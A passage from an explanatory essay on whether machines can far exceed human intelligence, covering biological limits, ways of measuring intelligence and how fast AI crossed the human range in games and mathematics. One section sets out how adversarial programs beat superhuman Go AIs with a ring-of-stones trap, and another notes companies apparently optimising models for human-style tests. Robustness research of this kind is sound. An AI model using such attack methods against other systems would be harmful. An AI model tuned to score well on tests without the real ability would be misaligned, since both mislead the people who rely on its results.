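The third limit is communication. Nobody can copy the contents of their brain into someone else's, so people rely on language, teaching and institutions that outlast them. The limits also make one another worse. For example, a person short of time could in principle have other people do some of the computation, but would first have to take time to explain the problem to them.

This complicates the argument's second premise, that human limits come from biology and not from what is possible. Griffiths accepts that AI systems need not share the three limits, but he argues that much of what people admire in human thought, such as learning from a few examples and finding the parts of a problem, exists because of them. A system without those limits may never develop the same abilities. Griffiths expects AI to be a different kind of intelligence, which could be far better than people at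 some tasks and worse at others.

The change is clearest for communication. Engineers can copy what one machine has learned to all their other machines. They can also train one system on experience that many copies gather in parallel, which lets a program play more games of Go than any person could in several lifetimes.

A company can run many copies of an AI model at once. Over 24 hours in February 2025, DeepSeek's service produced 168 billion tokens, or about 1.94 million a second, on an average of just over 1,800 chips. At about 21 tokens a second per stream, that is roughly 92,000 streams of text at once. Larger companies had many times more chips.

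Those 92,000 streams were not learning from one another, though. They all used the same trained model, which didn't change as it ran, so one stream could benefit from another's work only if someone passed the text along or used it in later training. Human teams are still worse off. Sotala notes that forecasters who work in teams must each read much of the same background material, and can share what they know only as fast as they read and write. Copies of a model start with the same background, but also with the same blind spots, so agreement among a thousand copies is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people who learned separately.

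### Whether evolution left room for improvement

A limit can come from biology and still be close to the best possible. The rod cells in the human eye, for example, can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. Before concluding that human thought is far from optimal, we need some reason to think that evolution didn't bring it as close to the best possible as it brought the sensitivity of these cells.

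In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Bostrom and Sandberg suggest testing any proposed improvement to human beings by asking why evolution hasn't already made it. They accept three kinds of answer: conditions have changed since the trait evolved, people want something that evolution never selected for, or evolution had no way to produce the change.

All three apply to the brain to some degree. The brain is about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues found in 2014 that the brain uses about two-thirds of a five-year-old's resting energy, at an age when the rest of the body grows unusually slowly. A brain that needed more energy would have been a serious risk when food was scarce, but most people today could eat enough to support one. People also want to do physics, which, as Yudkowsky pointed out, their brains did not evolve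 to do.

The third answer matters most for machines, because engineers can start again with other materials. Evolution makes small changes to something that already works, and cells cannot make materials such as optical fibre. Moravec observed that neurons pass messages by releasing chemicals, a primitive mechanism found even in bacteria, and that animals seem to be stuck with it.

The skull and the birth canal are the most familiar constraints, but the case for them is weaker. The traditional view is that a baby's head can't get any larger because walking upright requires a narrow pelvis. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued in 2012 that the mother's metabolism limits fetal growth before the pelvis does, because she can't supply enough energy for the fetus to keep growing. Either way, a newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size, so a limit on head size at birth doesn't directly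 determine how large the adult brain can be.

It is also unclear how much a larger brain would help. Sotala cites a correlation of 0.4 between brain size and general mental ability. A larger 2015 review by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 with IQ, which would account for only about 6% of the variation in scores. Comparisons between species are more encouraging. Sotala puts the human brain at only four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so a large gain in ability did not require an enormous increase in size. He also reports Yudkowsky's argument that size can't fully explain the gain, because brain size responds quickly to natural selection and the change from ape to human would have taken much less time if size were the only cause.

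The physicist Stephen Hsu argues more directly that humans are below even the biological ceiling. In *On the Genetic Architecture of Intelligence and Other Quantitative Traits* (2014), he argues that thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, that each has a tiny effect, and that the effects mostly add up. A simplified calculation shows how much room this would leave. Suppose 10,000 variants matter equally and each person has an even chance of getting the favourable version of each. The average person would have 5,000 favourable versions, with a standard deviation of 50. Someone six standard deviations above average, about one person in a billion, would have only 5,300. A person with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above average. Hsu has written that this corresponds to more than 1,000 IQ points, though he doubts that IQ scores mean anything at that level.

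He supports the argument with evidence from farming, where breeders have pushed traits such as the growth rate of chickens far outside the range of the original population. But fast-growing chickens often have weak legs and strained hearts, and combining so many variants that favour intelligence could also cause harm. Effects that add up among ordinary people may stop doing so long before 100 standard deviations. Some of the variants linked to test scores also have smaller effects when researchers compare siblings, which suggests that family circumstances explain part of the link.

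These objections refute the figure of 100 standard deviations. They are much weaker against the claim that the most able people who have ever lived were below the biological maximum, because that claim requires only that some favourable variants keep adding a little at the top of the present range. Evolution therefore doesn't seem to have reached the ceiling even for brains made of ordinary cells, though this isn't direct evidence about machines.

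### Where brains still do better

Brains learn language from far less data than machines use. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, according to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Griffiths calculated that the 400 billion tokens behind GPT-3, a leading language model in 2020, were equivalent to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. At the same rate, Qwen3's training data is equivalent to about 450,000 years.

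Some of this gap comes from an unfair comparison. Qwen3 handles 119 languages and dialects and can answer many more factual questions than any 13-year-old. Children also learn from what they see, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as 36 trillion tokens of text. But blind children become fluent speakers too, so sight can't explain most of the difference.

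Griffiths suggests that evolution gives people the equivalent of pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large collection of text. The size of the genome limits how much evolution can pass on. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Anthony Zador's calculation that human DNA can hold no more than about one gigabyte, far too little to specify every synapse. Evolution must have passed on something more compact, such as a general layout for the brain and good rules for learning. If so, engineers might one day copy those rules, and a machine could then apply them to far more data than any person will ever see.

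Researchers have made some progress in training language models on less data. In 2023, the winning entries in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on no more than 100 million words, scored higher on the competition's tests than models trained on trillions of words. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues reported matching a standard training method with about a fifth of the data by using much more computation, partly by training several models and combining their predictions. Both results come from small models, and neither comes close to closing a gap of several hundred thousand times.

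The brain's energy advantage over AI is much larger in learning than in use. A brain running at 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for training its V3 model, which at 700 watts a chip is almost 2 million kilowatt-hours, over 500 times as much. But the company has to train the model only once. The 1,800 or so chips that ran its service would have drawn about 1.3 million watts at full power, or roughly 14 watts for each of the 92,000 streams of text. That is similar to the brain's 20 watts, though it excludes cooling and other equipment, and a stream of text is a small part of what a brain produces.

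Machines also lose time moving data. Before a chip can calculate with the numbers that make up a model, it has to fetch them from memory. An H100 can fetch about 3.35 trillion bytes a second and perform about 2,000 trillion simple operations in the same time, or about 600 for each byte fetched. When a model writes for one user, it needs only about two operations per byte, so more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle. A brain avoids much of this data movement because its synapses both store and process information.

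Companies get around the problem by serving many users together, so the chip fetches each number once and uses it for all of them. This makes many copies of a model cheap to run but does little to speed up any one copy.

Distance causes a similar problem. In a processor running at 2 billion cycles per second, light travels only 15 centimetres per cycle. A signal crossing a 300-metre data centre therefore takes at least 2,000 cycles, plus any delay in the network equipment. A fast signal can cross the brain in about a quarter of the time between two firings of a neuron at its peak rate. Engineers can build machines much larger than a brain, but in a larger machine, distant parts working on a single line of thought spend more time waiting for each other's signals.

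## Whether minds can be placed on one scale

Power is measured in watts and computing speed in calculations per second, but intelligence has no agreed unit. Anyone who says that a machine is far more intelligent than people therefore has to say what they are measuring. IQ scores and the Elo ratings of game players are two familiar candidates.

### IQ and Elo

An IQ score compares a person with other people. Psychologists give a test to a large sample, rank the results and assign scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. Someone with a score of 130 did better than about 98% of the sample. The scale has no zero point that represents a complete lack of intelligence, so an IQ of 140 doesn't represent twice as much intelligence as an IQ of 70.

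IQ is a rank among people, so a score higher than any person's has no clear meaning. On the bell curve psychologists use, an IQ of 200 corresponds to about one person in 76 billion. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, puts the number of people who have ever lived at about 100 billion. A score of 200 would therefore be roughly the highest in history, and nobody would have reached 300. Hsu's figure of more than 1,000 points has the same problem.

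A machine can take an IQ test, but we may learn little from its score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, note that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, which doesn't establish that they match people in general. An IQ test contains only a few kinds of puzzle. It is informative about people because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarise with a single factor called g. This pattern describes humans and need not hold for machines. A pocket calculator, for example, is excellent at arithmetic but can't do the other kinds of test. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who points out that test designers include only tasks that humans can do. Such tests would therefore miss any ability that no human has.

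Elo ratings don't have this ceiling, because they come from results alone. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the formula for the stronger player's expected score per game is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. For a rating gap of 700 points, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−1.75)), or about 0.98, which is about 98 points in 100 games. Ratings can keep rising as long as some player, human or not, beats the previous best.

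But a rating means something only within one game. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change none of its predictions. Chess and Go results each determine the gaps between players of that game, and no result connects the two scales. The game also limits how large a gap can be. Nobody can get 700 points ahead of a competent adult at noughts and crosses, because a competent adult can always force a draw. In a game with a lot of luck, the best player still loses fairly often to a good one, which keeps their ratings close together.

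### A universal measure

A measure of general intelligence has to combine many tasks. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known such measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), they had examined more than 70 existing definitions.

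In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess. Legg and Hutter argue that almost any game, problem or test fits this form.

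Their measure adds up an agent's performance in every environment whose behaviour a computer program could describe:

intelligence of the agent = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

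The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they think intelligent agents should prefer simple explanations. For example, people asked what follows 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty, since an extremely complicated environment could still give the full reward whatever the agent does.

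AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed earlier, gets the highest possible score. No computer could run AIXI, and no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness therefore describe the measure as a theoretical definition unsuitable for testing real agents directly, and develop an approximation.

The harder problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or in the theory's terms, on the reference machine that runs it. Take two agents and just two environments, one with a complexity of 1 and the other with a complexity of 3:

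| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The weights are 2^(−1) = 0.5 and 2^(−3) = 0.125, which puts A ahead:

A: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.4625
B: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 1.0 = 0.375

On another reference machine, environment 2 might have the shorter program. If the two complexities swap, B leads by a wide margin:

A: 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1625
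B: 0.125 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5625

Neither agent has changed. In many other uses of complexity, mathematicians can ignore the choice of machine because it changes the length of any shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits. Here the length is an exponent, so a ten-bit difference changes a weight about a thousandfold.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can overturn almost any ranking. Any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine, and an AIXI designed for one machine can score close to the minimum on another. Their proof uses an environment that permanently stops rewarding an agent once it departs from a chosen policy. They construct a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it outweighs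 nearly all other environments in the score.

The size of the gap between two agents' scores is as unreliable as their order. In another of their examples, the first action leads either to full reward forever or to none. If that environment carries 99.9% of the weight, the first action alone determines whether an agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001.

One solution would be to find a natural reference machine. Leike and Hutter consider the machines in their proofs unnatural, but Markus Müller had earlier tried and failed to identify a natural one. A second solution would be to drop the weights and call one agent more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that this never happens across all computable environments, because whatever an agent does, some environment rewards exactly that behaviour and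 punishes everything else.

People have no reason to care about most of those environments. Bill Hibbard makes a similar point in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), remarking that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI. Google's driving system would do better because it starts with knowledge of the world it drives in. To judge machines on Earth, somebody has to choose which environments count, because the mathematics doesn't determine that.

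### Zenil's compression test

Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues tried to keep human preferences out of their test of superintelligence, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes an earlier version of the test, called SuperARC.

The test treats intelligence as the ability to find short explanations for data. For example, a program could reproduce the first hundred square numbers by listing them all, but a much shorter one could multiply each number from 1 to 100 by itself. Only the shorter program also gives the next number in the series. Zenil and his colleagues proved a general equivalence between compressing data and predicting them. He told Nautilus in *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that the history of science is basically a history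 of compression. Astronomers, for example, replaced long records of the planets' positions with a model that could predict them.

The researchers tested language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen, on increasingly complex problems. The tasks were to extract a model from data, to work backwards from a result to its cause, and to continue or generate short sequences. According to King's College London, the models mostly failed to get beyond "print" solutions, which repeat the data, like the program that lists all hundred squares. Performance fell as problems of the same type became slightly harder. Some newer models did worse than the versions they replaced, which the researchers took as a sign that companies were optimising for tests based on human abilities.

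The test still depends on a choice about which abilities count. Zenil told Nautilus that his team wanted to test abilities useful in science, not social intelligence. That is reasonable, but someone interested in negotiation or nursing would choose differently. He also defines a superintelligence as a system that is flawless at abstraction and at prediction wherever prediction is possible. No human could meet that standard, and a machine could be far better than every human without meeting it.

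The results are also weak evidence about current systems' capabilities. King's College London reported the main findings in April 2025, and models have changed a great deal since. Zenil said that models cannot do anything new once they run out of things they have seen before. Yet the same article opens with an amateur, Liam Price, who used ChatGPT to solve a mathematical problem that had been open for 60 years, and the main logical step came from the model. Zenil says the systems behind recent results of this kind also use symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules. He may be right, but then the test results apply to only one component of the systems people use. Zenil also has a commercial interest in the subject. He founded Oxford Immune Algorithmics, a company that applies what it calls superintelligence to healthcare, and his team recommends combining symbolic methods with machine learning.

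If newer models really did get worse at compression while improving at other tasks, that would suggest that a machine's abilities don't all rise together, a possibility that critics of a single scale rely on.

### The case against a single line

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued in the magazine that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) says there is no scientific evidence for ranking animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at most other things. Kelly thinks every mind is a bundle of abilities, each with its own scale. He is criticizing a graph in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but the objection applies equally to Yudkowsky's line from the mouse to Einstein and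 beyond.

Kelly also argues from engineering that designers always face trade-offs, so a machine that does everything cannot do each thing as well as a specialised machine. Machines as a group run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He expects the same of AI, and concludes that "no one entity will do all we do better".

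The trade-off argument implies that a general AI would lose to specialised programs, but it gives no reason to think the AI would lose to people, who are generalists too. The trade-off is also less severe for software, because an AI can store many specialised programs and run whichever suits the task, whereas a robot that runs, lifts and cuts has to carry all its equipment at once. Yampolskiy makes this point about algorithms in general.

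Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful version of the objection. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no principled way to list them all or weigh them against one another. They argue that if one scoring method gave a system an intelligence of 3.56, an equally plausible method would give it a very different number. This is the same problem as with the two toy agents, but it doesn't depend on reference machines.

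Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within the same subject. An image classifier might label thousands of photographs correctly and then confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. They argue that one such mistake doesn't place the classifier far below us on a single scale, because people also have blind spots, such as optical illusions, and nobody takes those as proof that humans lack general intelligence. They are equally cautious about successes, and infer little about a machine's other abilities from a high score on one test.

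Superhuman Go programs are hard to place on a single scale because they can fail in strange ways at Go itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) describes a program trained to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The program lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then gradually surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late. The attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and it could win even when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, a good Go player, learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

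KataGo's developer then added examples of such attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers adapted their attacking program to the new versions. One adaptation won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. Another won 56% against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was searching about 65,000 positions a move. The new training made the attack harder but did not remove the weakness, and a human player would easily handle the positions involved.

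These results also contradict an assumption behind Elo ratings, that players can be ranked from weakest to strongest. An early attacking program beat KataGo but lost easily to human amateurs, whom KataGo would beat almost every time, so no set of three ratings can predict all of these results.

The example has limits. Researchers found the weakness by training a program against KataGo over a huge number of games, and the human who exploited it had studied that program's play. The dangerous rings are so rare in ordinary games that they hardly affect KataGo's results, but an opponent who knows about them can produce one in game after game. How much a weakness matters depends partly on whether somebody is trying to exploit it.

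### Beating people at nearly everything

One system can still be better than another at nearly every task that matters. Decathlon officials use a somewhat arbitrary table to convert times and distances into points, and a different table could reverse a close result. But an athlete who wins all ten events finishes first under any sensible table. Similarly, the toy agents' ranking changed with the weights only because each agent was better in one of the two environments. If A had scored higher in both, no choice of weights could have put B ahead.

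A few exceptions make less difference than critics of a single scale suggest. Suppose an AI beats the best person by 0.2 on each of 99 tasks and loses by 0.9 on one. The AI has the higher weighted average unless that one task carries more than about 18% of the total weight. For most purposes, nobody would give one task in a hundred that much weight. Someone choosing a system to defend against attackers might, because attackers would concentrate on the weakness.

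Taken too far, the argument about weights would also rule out comparisons that nobody doubts. Chollet cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average if every logically possible problem counts the same. By that measure, a person does no better than random guessing. People still beat random guessing at almost everything anybody wants done, because real problems have regularities that a mind can learn.

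Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require a single scale either, because an evaluator can compare a system with people one domain at a time. Someone still has to choose the domains and decide what counts as greatly exceeding people in each. The definition covers "virtually all" domains, which leaves room for exceptions such as the ring of stones, so a system could meet it even if Kelly is right that no machine will do everything better.

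Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a system is unlikely. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as brains and machines have different designs. This prediction about machines doesn't follow from the fact that intelligence has many dimensions, just as the number of events in a competition doesn't determine whether one athlete can win them all. Whether the prediction holds depends on how much training a machine for some abilities also improves the rest, and how quickly engineers can repair the gaps.

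A machine could also matter a great deal without meeting Bostrom's definition. Yampolskiy argues that an AI would be dangerous if it were superior to people in just a few strategic domains.

### Counting possible minds

In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) conclude that "the majority of possible minds is more intelligent than human minds". They treat the space of possible minds as the set of possible cognitive algorithms, and reason that human minds can carry out only a limited number of them.

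The word "majority" is ambiguous here because the set of minds is infinite. In his 2014 paper, Yampolskiy treats every mind as a computer program, and therefore as a whole number that encodes the program. A proportion of an infinite list depends on the order of the list. Half the whole numbers are even when they are listed as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Listing two odd numbers before each even one, as in 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, still includes every number exactly once, but only a third are even. Reordering can also change the proportion of minds that are more intelligent than humans, provided that infinitely many are more intelligent and infinitely many are less.

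Yampolskiy shows that there are infinitely many slow minds by taking one mind and adding a delay of one nanosecond after every step of its thinking, then two nanoseconds, and so on without end. Eventually the delays are so long that the mind could not answer a simple question in a human lifetime. Infinitely many possible minds are therefore less capable than people on any measure that counts time.

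A better argument for the majority claim would start from size, although bigger minds needn't be more intelligent. Only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, and infinitely many are longer, so if a human mind corresponds to a program of some particular length, nearly all possible minds are bigger. But in another of Yampolskiy's examples, someone copies a mind and changes only its favourite number, then repeats this with larger and larger numbers. The programs eventually become longer than any limit without the minds becoming any cleverer.

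Weighting programs by length, as Legg and Hutter weight environments, would make the proportions well defined. But short programs would then get most of the weight, and many of them might be much less capable than a person. The proportions would also depend on the reference machine. Nobody has found a way to count minds that avoids these problems, so the claim about the majority has no clear meaning yet.

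Premise 5 of the case for a wide margin requires only that engineers can build some machine far above the best humans, and the programs they might build are a tiny and unusual selection from all possible programs.

### Far above people and still close to them

How far an AI is from humans also depends on what it is compared with. Yampolskiy calls the differences between human minds trivial beside the full range of possible designs, and a language model might also be close to people on that scale. Unlike most possible programs, it has learned human languages, knowledge and some mistakes from human writing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare AI with animals instead, and call it the strangest intelligence that people have encountered so far. A system could be much stranger than an octopus, outperform every person at most tasks, and still resemble people more than a randomly chosen possible mind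 would.

The same is true of performance. Suppose possible scores on a task run from 1 to 1,000,000, people score between 100 and 200, and an AI scores 2,000. The AI leads the best person by 1,800 points, or 18 times the human range, but it has covered less than 0.2% of the distance between the best human score and the maximum.

Those figures depend on the scale as well. If researchers used the logarithm of each score, people would be between 2 and 2.3, the AI at 3.3 and the maximum at 6. The AI's lead would shrink to about three times the human range, but it would have covered 27% of the distance from the highest human score to the maximum. The AI beats every person on either scale, but whether it counts as close to them depends on which scale the researchers choose.

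## How wide the human range is

The human range in brain design is narrow, and genetics shows this better than the list of shared brain parts that Yudkowsky relied on. Two unrelated people differ in about one letter of DNA in a thousand. A person and a chimpanzee differ in about one in 80, not counting stretches of DNA that only one of the species has. By that measure, the village idiot is about twelve times closer to Einstein than to a chimpanzee.

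Small differences in DNA can have large effects, though. In phenylketonuria, faults in one gene stop the body from breaking down a component of protein, and a child who doesn't get a special diet from birth usually develops a severe intellectual disability. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, makes a similar point about running. Good and bad runners have nearly identical bodies, but the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners. Similar brains could also perform very differently.

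### Performance

AI Impacts argues that the range of human performance is large compared with the range below human level. On most tasks, some people can't do the task, a few are world champions, and others fall everywhere in between. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The researchers and entrants were already good enough to be in their fields, so the range across the whole population is probably wider.

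Such figures depend partly on the choice of task. The Putnam organisers set problems hard enough to separate the best students, and an easier paper would have produced far fewer zeros. Discovering general relativity is an even worse test, since people consider it a mark of genius because almost nobody could have done it. On such a task, the best person would look infinitely better than the rest even if human abilities were very close together. AI Impacts also grants that some of the differences may come from learning or from skills that have little to do with intelligence.

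The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by looking at abilities measured on an absolute scale, where twice the score means twice as much of what is measured. He cites a 1935 survey of human capacities by David Wechsler, who later designed widely used IQ tests. When Wechsler compared the best and worst of a thousand people, the best often scored only two or three times as high as the worst. For example, most people can repeat only four or five digits backwards, and few can repeat many more or fewer. Gwern thinks much higher scores are possible, since trained memory experts can recall hundreds of digits.

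He suggests that larger differences appear when an achievement depends on several abilities multiplied together. Shockley had proposed much the same explanation for scientific publications. He listed eight factors, such as finding a good problem and recognising a worthwhile result, and calculated that someone 50% better on all eight would publish about 25 times as much:

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 25.6

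Few people are near the top on every factor, so the real range should be smaller than multiplying the factors' ranges implies. If each of the eight factors has a 2.5-fold range between the best and worst of a thousand people, multiplying the ranges gives about 1,500-fold. But if the factors vary independently and the logarithm of each follows a bell curve, the range of the product is only about 13-fold. That is close to what Shockley found in laboratories, so his evidence and Gwern's are compatible.

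If a scientist's productivity is the product of eight factors, machines could far surpass humans. Engineers could in principle improve every factor at once, and a system twice as good as the best scientist on all eight would be 256 times as productive. But this assumes that the factors still multiply beyond the human range, and some of them might have little room for improvement.

Training complicates all these comparisons. A thousand years ago most people couldn't read, and schools have since greatly raised the typical person's performance without changing the brain's design. Giving everyone the same unfamiliar task can reduce the problem. In an experiment from the 1960s, monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn to pick the odd object out of a group, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The gap in trials between the children and the monkeys was about as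 large as the gap between the children and the best humans. But the children learned about twice as fast as the monkeys, while the best humans learned five and a half times as fast as the children. The result comes from a single old study, and the children's brains were still developing, so it can't settle how wide the adult range is.

### The mutation argument

Even an exact measurement of the human range might reveal little about how hard it is to build something more intelligent. AI Impacts bases this argument on harmful mutations. Every child is born with dozens of new mutations, a few of them harmful. Natural selection removes the slightly harmful ones only gradually, so everybody carries some from earlier generations. The number in the population depends on how often new ones appear, how much harm each does and how strongly selection acts against them, not on whether a better brain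 is possible.

Some invented numbers show how this could spread people out below a peak. Suppose that the average person carries 100 harmful mutations that affect thinking, with a standard deviation of 10, and that each reduces performance by 1%. Performance, as a share of what an undamaged brain could do, would then be:

| Person | Harmful mutations | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly the best of a thousand | 70 | 49% |
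| Average | 100 | 37% |
| Roughly the worst of a thousand | 130 | 27% |
| Nobody alive | 0 | 100% |

The best of the thousand performs about 1.8 times as well as the worst. The table would be the same whether an engineer could easily redesign the undamaged brain to perform a hundred times better or no improvement on it were possible, so people who knew only how much they differed from one another couldn't tell which was true.

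As AI Impacts puts it, you can often make a machine worse by breaking a random piece, but that doesn't mean you can improve it by adding one. The argument also makes the human range weaker evidence that exceeding it is hard.

In the example, someone with no harmful mutations would perform twice as well as the best of the thousand, so it doesn't rule out better human brains. Hsu's argument about genetic variants is partly about removing such mutations. The example's invented numbers give a range slightly below Gwern's two or three, but slightly different numbers would give another range. Gwern says he is still waiting for someone to derive his figure from mutation and selection. Mutations also explain only part of the differences between people. Upbringing, education and common genetic variants that may not be harmful contribute too.

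AI Impacts proposes evidence that would be more informative. For example, if people became much more intelligent when their brains used more energy for thinking, that would suggest that larger or more powerful systems could be much more intelligent than humans.

### How long games took

The third way to measure the human range is by how long machines take to cross it. AI Impacts first estimated about 40 years each for chess and draughts, and about 25 for Go. Its later pages revised these figures and added other tasks. In the table, each crossing starts when machines reached the level of a human beginner.

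| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | About 2019 | About 21 |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the time at 49 years, but both the start and end dates are debatable. The start date, 1957, comes from a graph by Moravec that gives a program from that year an Elo rating of about 800, roughly that of a beginner, without citing a source. The end date, 2006, is when the program Rybka reached 2902, above the highest rating any human had achieved. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't establish a higher rating. Using that match as the end date would give 40 years.

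The dates for draughts are also uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* takes most of them from Wikipedia, where the group found several discrepancies, and calls the data somewhat unreliable. Arthur Samuel demonstrated a program on television in 1956 that probably played at beginner level or better. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he was ill. Even if machines didn't reach beginner level until 1961, they took 33 years to get from there to champion level.

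Early Go programs didn't play in tournaments, so records of them are poor. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) relies on informed guesses that they had passed human beginners by 1987. She considers 2017 a reasonable date for when they passed the best humans. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May of that year, and a later version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. She reasons that if the May version could win even 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the later version should have been able to win more than half of its games against him.

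AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) reports that machines took about 21 years to go from beginner to strong professional level at StarCraft, a video game in which players manage an economy and an army at the same time.

ImageNet is the exception. The test asks for up to five guesses at what a photograph shows, out of a thousand categories. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) tested five people, all members of the group or their friends, who got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. The program AlexNet beat that median in 2012 with 84.7%. In 2015 another program got 95.5% right, just above the 94.9% of a person who had studied the categories. But hardly anyone practises labelling ImageNet photographs, so the gap between a beginner and the better of two trained people is probably much smaller than the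 full range would be if millions competed, as they do at chess.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had found Yudkowsky's drawing convincing and expected machines to pass from an ordinary person's level to a genius's almost at once. In *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* (2017), he describes how the histories Grace collected made him doubt this. Those histories are good evidence that machines don't always cross the human range quickly.

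Past crossings of the human range are a weaker guide to how long the next one will take. Calendar years don't measure effort, and companies now spend far more on AI than anyone spent on chess in the 1960s. Most of the slow cases are games, and AI Impacts warns that other tasks may differ. Training can also be much faster than development. In 2017 the program AlphaZero started with random chess moves and overtook the best existing program after about four hours of training, but only after researchers had worked for decades on how to build such a system.

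### Recent tests

Machines have crossed much of the human range in competition mathematics in a few years. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the MATH test in 2021, the best language model they tried solved about 7% of its problems. A computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics got about 40%, and a student with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, got 90%. Google's Minerva reached 50% in June 2022 and OpenAI's o1 reached 95% in September 2024. Machines went from just above the PhD student's score to above the medallist's in about 27 months, though the two models were tested under different conditions. Minerva chose its answers by a vote over many attempts, while o1 had one attempt at each problem in a subset of 500.

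The International Mathematical Olympiad tests only the top of the human range. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took three days on one problem, while students get nine hours over two days for the whole paper. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, the minimum for gold, working in ordinary language within the students' time limit. Olympiad officials graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its own. Five students still beat both systems that year, with full marks.

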